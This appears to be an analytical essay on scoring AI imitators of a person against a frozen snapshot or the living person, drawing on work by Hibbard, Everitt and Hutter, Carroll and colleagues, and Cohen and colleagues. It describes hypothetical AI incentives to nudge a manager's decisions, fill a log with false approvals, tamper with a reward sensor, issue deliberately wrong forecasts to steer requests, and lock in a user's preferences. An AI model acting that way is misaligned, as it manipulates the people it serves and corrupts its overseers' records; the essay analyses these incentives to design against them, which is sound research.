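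Claim 9 also isn't enough protection for an imitator's designers, because it covers only the predictive model, and the person is part of the world that model describes. In the gridworld, the agent is supposed to move diamonds and earn reward for correctly believing that it has moved them. An imitator with the same kind of reward could push the manager from 60% to 95%, correctly believe that the manager had changed, and get the better score without changing its predictive model. To remove that gain, designers must hold fixed both the model's description of how the person responds now and its method of predicting how they will respond later.

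### Scoring by today's model or a later one

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. He judges that future by a fixed standard, his present motives, and so rejects it.

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proposes a design for powerful AI systems in which two agents work in sequence. The learning agent watches people interact with other AI systems and reports a model of the world that includes each person's values. It does nothing else, and it can't make the history of those interactions easier to model because that history is already over when it reports.

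The acting agent then uses the modelled people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. If it consulted each person as they would be in that future, it would have a reason to make people easier to satisfy. Hibbard therefore has it consult the modelled person as they were when the acting agent took over, and this earlier version explores a simulation of the future and rates it. He also fixes the list of people whose ratings count, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

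For an imitator, the choice is between two quantities to minimise:

Present-model scoring: Σ L(q_t, M_k)

Later-model scoring: Σ L(q_t, M_t)

Both sums run over future steps t, and the imitator plans at step k. With later-model scoring, the best answer at each step is M_t itself, which leaves a loss of H(M_t), the entropy of the model at that time. Any action that makes the later model more confident therefore improves the score. With present-model scoring, the lowest possible loss on a given request is H(M_k), whatever happens to the model afterwards.

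Suppose M_k estimates a 60% approval rate for the manager on borderline requests because the imitator assigns equal probability to true rates of 90% and 30%. The table shows the lowest expected loss per request, in nats, under each kind of scoring. The last column shows the expected loss against the manager's real answers if the imitator outputs its later model.

| Plan | Later model | Present-model scoring | Later-model scoring | Later model against real answers |
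|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Find out the true rate | 90% or 30% | 0.673 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Nudge the manager to 95% | 95% | 0.673 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Fill the log with false approvals | 95% | 0.673 | 0.199 | 1.229 |

Later-model scoring rewards honest learning, but it rewards nudging more. It rewards falsifying the log as much as nudging if the learning program treats the log as accurate. Present-model scoring gives the imitator no reason to do any of the three.

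Everitt and Hutter describe an agent with the same choice. It plays chess while learning what its designers value, and it can choose between a neutral outcome, worth 0, and losing. It assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and one-third to its being worth +1. Losing therefore has an expected value of −1/3 by its present beliefs, so it should choose the neutral outcome. But if it judges outcomes by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, it can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. It will then conclude that losing was good and expect a value of 1.

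Present-model scoring takes the incentive in later-model scoring out of the objective, so the protection doesn't depend on using a short-sighted learning algorithm, which trains each answer only on its immediate score. If a designer used such an algorithm with later-model scoring, Krueger and colleagues would call the incentive hidden rather than absent.

### When one model supplies both the answer and the score

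An imitator that outputs M_k, the system's present model of the person, would match its target perfectly even if the model described somebody else. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the imitator resembles the person.

The logarithmic score can even favour a worse model. For the borderline requests, a model that predicts 99% has a loss of only 0.056 when scored against its own predictions, while an accurate model scored the same way has a loss of 0.673. Against the manager's real answers, the 99% model's loss would be 1.848. If training could change the model to improve its score against its own predictions, it would push the model towards certainty about everything.

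The model's accuracy has to come from comparing its predictions with answers the person has given. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the agent a separate training objective until a chosen step, which might depend on how accurate its predictions have become. The agent then switches to its mature utility function. He expects learning to continue after the switch in many real settings, with the two objectives mixed or used in alternating periods.

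Hibbard also explains why forward planning can't replace learning. A planner predicts the future with the model it already has, so it can't discover that another model would predict better. The agent has to learn that by looking back at its history.

A present-model imitator can therefore use two programs. The learner fits the model to recorded answers, and the planner uses M_k to choose actions but cannot adjust it. This answers the objection that the system merely agrees with itself, because the person's real answers now correct the model. But new information about the person still doesn't improve the planner's score. Finding out whether the manager's true rate is 90% or 30% would improve the later-model score by 0.205 nats per request but leave the present-model score unchanged. The planner therefore gains nothing by sending the manager an unusual claim just to see what they would do.

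If the planner accounts for time-inconsistency, it will see such information as harmful, because its later self would answer 90% or 30%. Those answers add an average of 0.252 nats of loss per request when scored against today's 60%. Everitt and Hutter predict the same resistance to learning in agents that use their current beliefs as the standard.

Designers can make the planner ignore time-inconsistency and add a separate rule for consulting the person, such as the information threshold in *Just Imitate Humans?*. Consultation takes up the person's time, and someone has to decide how much information is worth an interruption. Treating the person as a hidden quantity to be learned would make information valuable again, but the imitator might be able to shape the evidence.

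Hibbard's agent protected its sensors because it needed the information they supplied. A present-model planner doesn't need the information in the log, so it has no reason either to corrupt the log or to keep it accurate.

Separating the programs also leaves the learner with a live target. This is harmless as long as the learner can only fit answers that already exist, as in Hibbard's learning agent. But developers may release several versions, see which predicts people best, and build on that one. This can favour versions whose outputs make people more predictable, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. The separation must therefore also cover how developers choose which version to release.

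Planning by today's model has another drawback, which Everitt and colleagues describe as a lack of proactiveness. Even if the imitator knows that an audit in March will make the manager stricter, it still plans by the manager's present standard, so it has no reason to hold back doubtful approvals in February that the manager may soon regret.

Hibbard was unsure how often the standard should change. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he says that the acting agent should periodically relearn people's values to keep up with them, but that letting its utility function evolve could also be risky. The proofs that agents preserve their utility functions don't settle the matter, because they cover changes the agent chooses to make, whereas here the designers would build the change in. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he says the agent relearns its models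 of people periodically, perhaps at every step. He still leaves open how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

All of this assumes a reasonably accurate model. Hibbard points out in a 2013 note that bad models also cause simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### A model that the person can see

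The privacy assumption behind Claims 8 and 9 is reasonable for a robot's map of a room, which affects the room only through what the robot does. But an imitator's output shows the person the system's model of them. A manager who opens a queue of drafted approvals can see what the system predicts they will decide. If a planner chooses each draft, the assumption can still hold formally, because showing a draft is an action. If the system automatically displays M_k, every revision of the model changes what the manager reads, so the model is no longer private.

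People may respond to a prediction about themselves even when they can't see what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants. Most of the studies were based on a choice between two boxes. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told some participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 only if the system had predicted they would take it alone. Since the contents were already settled, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

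In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents. Across the first two studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Participants had no information about the system's accuracy, and no algorithm was making predictions. In a third study, which used everyday scenarios, predictions attributed to a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than those attributed to AI, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

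The last study had 201 participants make the choice five times and learn the prediction after each round. The system predicted the same choice every time for a given participant, yet its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado interpret the rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of it has a more ordinary explanation. That part came from participants for whom the system always predicted taking both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they had a financial reason to stop taking it alone. The earlier studies are better evidence that the mere presence of a prediction can influence people, though none of the four tested a system that imitated a particular person.

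If a manager drifts towards the drafts they read, present-model scoring of a given request doesn't reward the imitator for the drift. The drift can still mislead the people who check the model. In the last study, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points while the predictions stayed the same. Developers who saw a similar rise in an imitator's accuracy might conclude that its model of the manager had improved, when in fact the manager had moved towards the model.

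## The case for keeping the living person as the standard

A living person can answer a question that nobody thought of when training began. Suppose an employee claims the cost of a kennel for their dog during a business trip. The expenses policy doesn't mention pets, and the manager has never seen such a claim. A record of the manager's old decisions contains no such case, and a model fitted to them can only extrapolate from claims about hotels and taxis, but the manager can look at the claim and decide.

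Unforeseen cases may be common, because an imitator's answers affect which requests arrive next. If it wrongly approves a first-class ticket, other employees may cite that approval in their own claims. The manager's old decisions include no claims that cite such a precedent, so there is no record of how the manager would handle them.

### Compounding errors

The simplest way to learn from a record is behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict the person's action in each recorded situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of its errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of decisions in the task, and let ε be the imitator's error rate in the situations the person would encounter. J(π) is the expected total cost of following policy π, with a cost of at most 1 per decision, and π*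 is the person's own policy. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a bound on the expected number of bad decisions an imitator makes in a task of T decisions. If its error rate is ε, the probability that the first mistake comes at decision t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If every decision after that is also bad, the total is T − t + 1 bad decisions. Weighting these totals by their probabilities and adding them up gives roughly T²ε at most. With an error rate of 1%, the expected number is about 0.5 in a task of 10 decisions, 2 in a task of 20, and 37 in a task of 100.

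One remedy is to ask the person about the situations that the imitator's own behaviour leads to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The program learns from demonstrations by the person.
2. The imitator acts, and the developers record the situations it reaches.
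3. The person says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program retrains on all the answers collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

If ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. When the person can quickly put things right, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. With u at 1 and an error rate of 1%, the expected extra cost of a 100-decision task is at most 1. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

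In step 3, a model fitted to old decisions is a poor substitute for the person, because the imitator's mistakes lead to situations unlike those in the record. These theorems assume the person never changes, so they support having someone to ask, but they don't show that the person's later self is a better standard than their earlier self.

### When a record may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that researchers have overstated the disadvantage of learning from a record. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probability of a whole sequence of decisions, which allows a tighter analysis than counting separate mistakes. They prove that, for a given number of recorded episodes, the reward lost through imperfect imitation can grow in proportion to the task's length T instead of T². The proof assumes that the person always responds the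 same way in a given situation, and that the program uses one policy throughout the task and can represent the person's policy exactly. Without further assumptions, asking the person questions can't improve on this result. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not worsen the imitator's performance after the researchers adjusted the rewards for length.

That comparison counts whole episodes, though, and a person who comments on an episode of 1,000 steps has to make 1,000 judgements. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual judgements instead. Their method has the person judge one situation per round. They prove that it can beat behaviour cloning if the person can recover easily from mistakes and if giving an answer on request doesn't take much more effort than recording a decision. On several of their simulated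 robot tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

Both sets of proofs assume realizability, meaning that the person's policy is among those the program can represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it isn't. Even if the program can represent a close approximation to the person, training with the logarithmic loss may select a model whose mismatch with them grows with the sequence's length. The same barrier applies to any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including interactive methods. Access to the living person therefore doesn't make up for a model that can't represent them.

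The problem can be worse for physical movements. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that arise.

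### Information missing from the record

People often act on information that the imitator can't see. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a simple game in which one of several levers is correct for the whole episode. An expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The imitator doesn't know, but after each pull it receives a signal, sometimes false, about whether that lever was correct.

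In one version with five levers, the expert errs 20% of the time and 30% of the signals are false. An imitator trained only on the expert's record picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it. Even after 2,000 steps, it does no better than the 20% expected by chance. An imitator trained on its own behaviour eventually matches the expert.

The failure comes from how the imitator interprets its past actions. If c is the correct lever and h is the history so far, the two imitators calculate

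Trained on the record: p(c|h) ∝ p(c) Π π*(a_i|c) p(o_i|a_i, c)

Trained on its own behaviour: p(c|h) ∝ p(c) Π p(o_i|a_i, c)

where a_i is the lever pulled at step i, o_i is the signal that follows, and the product runs over past steps. The extra factor, π*(a_i|c), is the probability that the expert would have pulled that lever. It belongs in the formula when the expert made the choice. But here the imitator made the choice at random, and it treats its own guess as expert advice.

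If the imitator pulls the first lever and receives a signal that the lever is wrong, the probability that it is correct should fall from 20% to about 10%. With the extra factor, the probability rises to 63%, and each further pull raises it again, even if the signals stay negative.

The same could happen with expense claims if the manager knows how much money the department has left and the imitator doesn't. After approving a few claims by guessing, the imitator might treat its own approvals as evidence that the department had plenty of money. A manager who reviewed the same claims would correct that mistake.

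Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. In the task with a two-legged robot, the imitators were told only whether they were running too fast or too slowly. Access to the last five steps made behaviour cloning perform sharply worse. DAgger did not decline as sharply, and it became better at predicting the expert's actions. In the task with a four-legged robot, the imitators received the target speed at step 200. All their errors then fell, but the DAgger imitators' errors fell especially far.

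These results don't prove that an imitator needs a person to question. Swamy and colleagues show that an imitator can also succeed in theory without querying an expert, if it can practise in its environment and compare its behaviour with recorded demonstrations. Practising is easier with a simulated robot than in a company, where employees remember earlier decisions.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

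Most formal work on imitation assumes that the environment restarts after each episode. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops this assumption. One example in the paper is a sales representative who emails potential clients and can't restart a relationship after a bad message. The paper's imitator learns while it works and sometimes hands a decision back to the person it imitates, called the demonstrator.

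It starts with a countable set of possible policies for the demonstrator, each with a prior weight w(π). After a history h, it updates the weights by

w(π|h) ∝ w(π) Π π(a_k|h_k)

where the product covers only the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action, and h_k is the history before step k. The imitator's own choices therefore don't count as evidence about the demonstrator, which avoids the mistake in the lever game.

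The imitator then ranks the policies by weight and keeps a top set. The policy ranked n belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n policies. A smaller α admits more policies, making the imitator more cautious. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it:

q(a|h) = min π(a|h)

Because these are minimums, they usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, r(h) = 1 − Σ q(a|h), the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

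In the earlier example, the manager's true approval rate might be 90% or 30%. Unlike the present-model planner, Cohen and colleagues' imitator would consult the manager. With both policies in its top set, it would approve 30% of requests, refuse 10% and send the other 60% to the manager. If the manager's true rate is 90%, the imitator and manager together will refuse 16% of requests, compared with 10% for the manager alone. As the manager's answers favour one policy, the other eventually drops out of the top set and the imitator consults the manager less often.

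### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 limits how much the imitator asks:

E[Σ r(h_t)³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over the imitator's unlimited lifetime, so it can be finite only if the probability of asking tends towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

Theorem 2 shows that the demonstrator's true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so designers need to choose an α well below w. As long as the true policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses on its own something the demonstrator would never do.

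Theorem 5 extends this protection to whole sequences of events. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator had made every decision. With s standing for the right-hand side of Theorem 1, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

This bound approaches zero as p does, so events that the demonstrator would make extremely unlikely remain unlikely, however bad they are. But the bound falls very slowly because p appears only inside logarithms. It drops below 1, where it starts to constrain the probability, only when p is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)).

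Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an attractive setting for photographs. Each client wants "yes" to each question with a probability of one-third, two-thirds or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies.

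A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under their own. Someone who always requires a Michelin star therefore leaves after one recommendation of a restaurant without one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Requests arrived on about three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4% of requests.

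The theorems don't explain why the simulation went so well. If the policies start with equal weights, Theorem 2 puts the chance of ever losing the true policy at no more than about five in a billion. But Theorem 1 only limits a sum to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, when that sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway. Theorem 5 would rule out an event only if its probability under the demonstrator were below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The simulation is evidence that the method can work much better than the theorems guarantee, at least when the demonstrator is simple and her preferences don't change.

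### How an influenced person becomes the correct target

Cohen and colleagues define the demonstrator's policy as a function of the whole history, π^d(a|h). Their theorems therefore allow the demonstrator to change with experience, and the imitator doesn't have to treat every change as an error. If the manager would approve 75% of borderline claims after a year of seeing how employees use the money, the correct approval rate for the imitator is then also 75%.

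The history also includes what the imitator has done. If the manager approves 60% of claims after ordinary summaries and 95% after months of slanted ones, both rates belong to the same policy, so 95% is the correct answer after the slanted summaries. The manager's later answers count fully toward the posterior unless designers add a filter.

In this respect, the living person resembles a frozen snapshot with a very long input. If a snapshot could predict how the past manager would respond after living through all those summaries, it would also give 95%. Designers who want 60% must decide which parts of the history may change the answer, because the definition of the demonstrator doesn't specify them.

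The theorems do limit some kinds of influence. If the imitator learned to write summaries from the manager, and the manager would never write slanted ones, the imitator won't write them either as long as the true policy is in its top set. But if a separate program writes the summaries, they count as part of the environment. Theorem 5 compares the imitator with a manager who reads the same slanted summaries, so it doesn't protect against them.

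Theorem 5 also requires fairness, meaning that the environment and the demonstrator respond to a decision the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator made it. A manager who reads claims less carefully because a machine now handles most of them violates this assumption. People like the participants in Naito and Shirado's experiments, who chose differently when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, might violate it too. Theorems 1 and 2 don't need fairness, but they don't compare what happens with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted alone.

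All the theorems assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because there will always be some mismatch between a computational model and a real demonstrator. They also can't say in general how to estimate w, which designers need in order to choose α. If the true policy is missing from the candidates, the top policies may agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, if none of them accounts for the manager's refusals after four o'clock, they may all give an approval rate of 60%. With no disagreement to prompt a question, the imitator won't ask the manager about late claims, even though the manager is still available to correct it.

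### A copy that drifts from its original

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes a program that would learn about a person from their behaviour, and from physics and psychology, until it had in effect become an emulation, or digital copy, of their mind. Until then, it would act on its best guess about the person's interests while continuing to improve that guess. The paper suggests making learning easier by giving the program recordings of the person's brain activity. These would become increasingly out of date as training progressed, so that the program had to predict the person's choices instead of reading them from the recordings.

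Even a perfect copy wouldn't stay accurate by itself. In the proposal, the author expects a copy made once to drift away from the original's state of mind, so that it would have to keep studying the original to understand her goals. The author also suspects that their near-perfect agreement would eventually weaken until the copy cared only somewhat about the original. Nobody has made such a copy, so the argument rests on plausibility. It applies most strongly to a copy that keeps running and accumulates its own experiences. A frozen snapshot that restarts from the same state for each question doesn't drift this way, although the original may still drift away from it.

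In the discussion below the proposal, one commenter expects a copy that runs much faster than its original to diverge quickly, given how much people's values change in ten years. The author replies that people usually endorse the changes in their own values. The commenter answers that this is largely because the people judging already have the new values. The same objection applies to using a living person as the standard. The fact that a manager is content to approve 95% of claims doesn't show that the change was good.

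Another commenter points out that it is hard to keep a separate model of a person up to date with their state of mind. Circumstances and the person's brain both change while the program collects data, and the program usually can't observe the brain. The commenter suggests that the AI learn a model of the whole world and extract its current model of the person from that. The author thinks this would be technically harder than pure imitation.

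### Preferences that form through interaction

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on research in psychology, economics and other fields to argue that people construct many of their preferences through interaction instead of retrieving ones they already have. They cite the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people form and adjust goals while acting instead of choosing them all in advance. This view challenges an assumption behind the arguments so far, that there is already a fact about what the person would say and the difficulty is finding it out.

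This view strengthens the case for the living person in new situations. A manager may have no opinion about kennels until the claim arrives, and may form one while talking to the employee and comparing the cost with a pet sitter's. A snapshot contains at most a tendency to form some opinion under certain conditions. Designers would have to predict the conversation in order to predict the opinion, but the living manager can actually have that conversation.

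But the research that Kanwal and Tran review also creates a problem for the live target. People's stated preferences can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rates than when they read the equivalent death rates. Making a choice can also change how much someone later values the options, especially if their initial preferences were weak. Asking the manager "Would you approve this claim?" may therefore lead to a different policy on kennels from asking "How much of this would you pay?" An imitator that consults the manager helps to create the answer that designers then score it against.

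For this reason, Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems affect a person's preferences over time, rather than simply follow the latest ones. Their goal is for people to endorse the changes on reflection and for manipulation to stay within limits. The logarithmic score tests neither condition, so designers who keep the living person as the standard would have to add such tests. They would also have to decide whose judgement counts when a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

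## Whether a fixed target removes the reason to change the person

Freezing the target prevents the imitator from directly affecting its score by changing the person's state of mind. If the manager goes from approving 60% of borderline requests to approving 95%, the target stays at 60%.

Another route runs through the requests themselves. Let d(x) be the share of requests that are of type x. The imitator's average loss against the snapshot is

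Σ d(x) [H(x) + D(x)]

where the sum runs over the types of request, H(x) is the entropy of the snapshot's response to x, and D(x) is the mismatch between the snapshot and the imitator. Freezing holds H(x) constant for each type but leaves d(x) free to change. The living person often determines d(x), because they write the requests or decide which ones to pass on. An imitator that changes the person can therefore still change its score, which is why it matters that a living person doesn't meet the privacy assumption behind current-reward-function optimisation.

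Krueger and colleagues distinguish concept shift, a change in how people respond to a given input, from covariate shift, a change in which inputs arise. With a frozen target, concept shift no longer affects the score, but covariate shift still does.

### Steering towards easy requests

Suppose half the requests are borderline and half are clear cases, which the manager at training time approved 95% of the time. A perfect imitator has an average loss of 0.673 nats on borderline requests and 0.199 on clear ones, or 0.436 overall. If borderline requests fall to one tenth of the total, the overall loss falls to 0.246, although the imitator answers no request any better. Under a live target with the original mix, nudging the manager into approving 95% of borderline requests would reduce the overall loss to 0.199. In this example, steering requests toward clear cases under a frozen target therefore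 reduces the loss by four-fifths as much as nudging the manager does under a live one.

Even if the snapshot never changes, the imitator could steer the manager by giving them a reason to send it fewer borderline claims. If it forecasts 40% approval on those claims instead of 60%, its loss on each rises by 0.081 nats. Over 100 requests, half of them borderline, this adds about 4.1 nats. If the manager then loses confidence in the imitator and sends it mostly clear cases, its loss falls by 0.190 nats per request, which offsets the added loss by the 22nd request afterwards.

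The size of the gain depends on how much more predictable some requests are than others. If the manager at training time had approved 60% of every kind of claim, changing the mix of claims would produce no gain.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) analyse the general problem in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They consider forecasts of an outcome under various circumstances, where the forecast may influence which circumstance arises but does not otherwise affect the outcome. The correct probabilities are then the same whatever the forecaster announces, just as a frozen target is the same whatever the imitator does. They prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still generally fail to make the correct forecast the best one.

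*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives a numerical example. A decision-maker wants a certain outcome and can choose between an action that produces it half the time and one that produces it a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster leads them to the first action and has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.562 nats. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false forecast because only the forecast for the chosen action is scored.

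### Taking predictability out of the score

The reward for steering comes mainly from H(x), which designers can calculate for every request if they have a fitted model of the past person. If they subtract it from the loss, only the mismatch D(x) remains. A perfect imitator then scores zero on both borderline and clear requests, so it gains nothing from changing the mix of the two. This is one advantage of a fitted model over a log of single decisions, which doesn't supply H(x). Boeken and colleagues propose a similar remedy for forecasting when the true probabilities are unknown. They score each forecast by an unbiased estimate of its divergence from the distribution it brings about.

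An imperfect imitator still gains by avoiding the requests it predicts badly. Suppose it forecasts 70% on borderline requests, where the snapshot gives 60%, and makes no error on clear ones. Its average mismatch falls from 0.011 nats when half the requests are borderline to 0.002 when a tenth are. This remaining gain of 0.009 nats is about a twentieth of the original 0.190.

Hudson proposes making two or more predictors compete, with each receiving its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict raises all their scores equally, so no predictor gains from doing it. With imitators, the subtraction cancels H(x), so nobody has to calculate it. However, the main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and two imitators with different weaknesses would still prefer different mixes of requests. In Hudson's experiments in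 a toy environment, training on this objective kept models from becoming manipulative. It also reduced manipulation that models had already learned, faster than merely removing the incentive did.

### When the original self favours the change

Carroll and colleagues raise a different objection, which concerns rewards and not imitation. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward at each step. To this they add a set of possible states of mind, each with its own reward function R_θ. The agent's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind. In the resulting dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), designers have to choose whose reward function evaluates each step. Two of the options are

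Real-time reward: Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Initial reward: Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where s_t is the state of the world and a_t the agent's action at step t. The live target is the imitation counterpart of real-time reward, and the frozen snapshot is the counterpart of initial reward.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the initial-reward objective can give an agent a reason to influence a person's later states of mind. Designers might not expect this, since those states don't appear in the objective. In the paper's conspiracy example, the best policy depends on when the designers learn Bob's reward function. If they learn it before he has seen any conspiracy theories, the best policy is to leave him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it is to keep showing him such material. If he later loses those beliefs by chance, the system will lead him back to them, whatever he wants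 by then.

They call this outcome reward lock-in. Periodic retraining may not end it, because a locked-in Bob would again say that he wants to stay as he is. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar weakness in personalised assistants, which aim at the preferences they currently infer for a user and don't allow for later changes in the user or society.

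The poet example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows influence in the opposite direction. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it, and it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant judged by that ambition does best by motivating him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike it, and his new reward function assigns −10 to every further step. The fixed standard has rewarded the assistant for moving Derek away from the preferences it was based on. Carroll and colleagues could have replaced −10 with any number, so there is no limit to how badly the initial-reward objective can do by the person's later standards.

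These results apply only partly to imitation, because an imitation score doesn't reward the outcomes that the original person wanted. An imitator that drafts Derek's emails is scored on whether it writes what he would have written. His ambition to become a poet may appear in the drafts, but whether he becomes one doesn't affect the score, as long as his requests stay the same.

| Result for initial reward | Under a frozen imitation score |
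|---|---|
| The system keeps doing what the person first wanted | Holds for answers: the imitator keeps giving those of training time |
| The system has a reason to return a changed person to their first state of mind | Holds only if the return would make requests easier |
| The system has a reason to move the person away from their first state of mind | Holds only if the changed person would send easier requests |
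| The outcome can be arbitrarily bad by the person's later standards | Holds for the mismatch with the living person |

As an example of the last row, if the snapshot approves a type of claim 99.9% of the time and the living manager now refuses all such claims, a perfect imitator of the snapshot has a loss of 6.9 nats per claim when scored against the living manager. The more confident the snapshot is, the larger this loss can be.

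A frozen imitator may also try to change the person's mind because the past person would have done so. Suppose the manager was strict at training time and readily told lenient colleagues to tighten up. Years later the manager has become lenient and asks the imitator for advice. An accurate imitation would argue for strictness, and the argument may persuade them. If the manager's later requests stay the same, the imitator gains nothing from persuading them, so this is side-effect influence. Under Carroll and colleagues' wider definition, it can still count as an incentive. They accept that initial reward removes "direct" incentives for influence, so some of the two sides' apparent disagreement here is over terms.

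Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives that address influence more directly. One evaluates each step by the reward function the person would have had without the system. This allows for natural change, but it still fails in the poet example if Derek would have kept his ambition. Another forbids any departure from the person's natural development, which in most of their examples permits only inaction. They propose a third, which allows influence only if the person would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. It often leads to inaction too.

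Kanwal and Tran suggest a less strict limit. Designers would compare the person's preferences under the system with those under a baseline, then cap both the total difference and the change at any single step. If designers can't observe the preferences directly, they can compare choices in a fixed context. For example, they could give the manager the same set of borderline claims every month. A move from 60% to 95% would then count against the system whether or not it improved the imitation score. The baseline is difficult to set because designers must estimate how the manager would have changed without the system.

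### Learning from answers that already exist

The opposing view is that ordinary supervised imitation creates no incentive to influence the person, so a frozen target has no such incentive to remove. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, distinguish strategic learners, which change the world as part of optimising their objective, from agnostic ones, whose effects on the world come later and are unintended. They prove that learning from data is not strategic. A training program draws pairs of situations and correct answers, (x, y), from some distribution and selects a function that predicts y from x. The choice of function doesn't change the probability of drawing any pair, so no function can score better by making the pairs easier to predict.

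Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set aside harm that follows deployment. Their example is Netflix, whose recommender learned from data about viewers' preferences and only afterwards led to binge viewing. They don't extend the proof to companies that train a product on data, release it and then keep training it on rewards from real users. They suggest that a chatbot rewarded in this way for making people happy might learn that people are happier when they're less intelligent.

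The proof applies to an imitator trained once on old answers. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Goodman (2026) trains language models to predict what a person says next in recorded conversations. Directly maximising the log-probability of the recorded words improved the models' predictions. The record in this setting is a frozen snapshot, so the two sides recommend much the same thing.

An imitator that keeps learning while people use it no longer meets the proof's main assumption that the choice of function does not change the distribution. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, says that predictions about people always have this effect. That is probably too strong, since a prediction that nobody sees or acts on affects nobody, but the claim does fit an imitator whose drafts the manager reads every day.

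Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*) that supervised imitation is unlikely to cause human extinction, even when the system is very capable. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards a good one.

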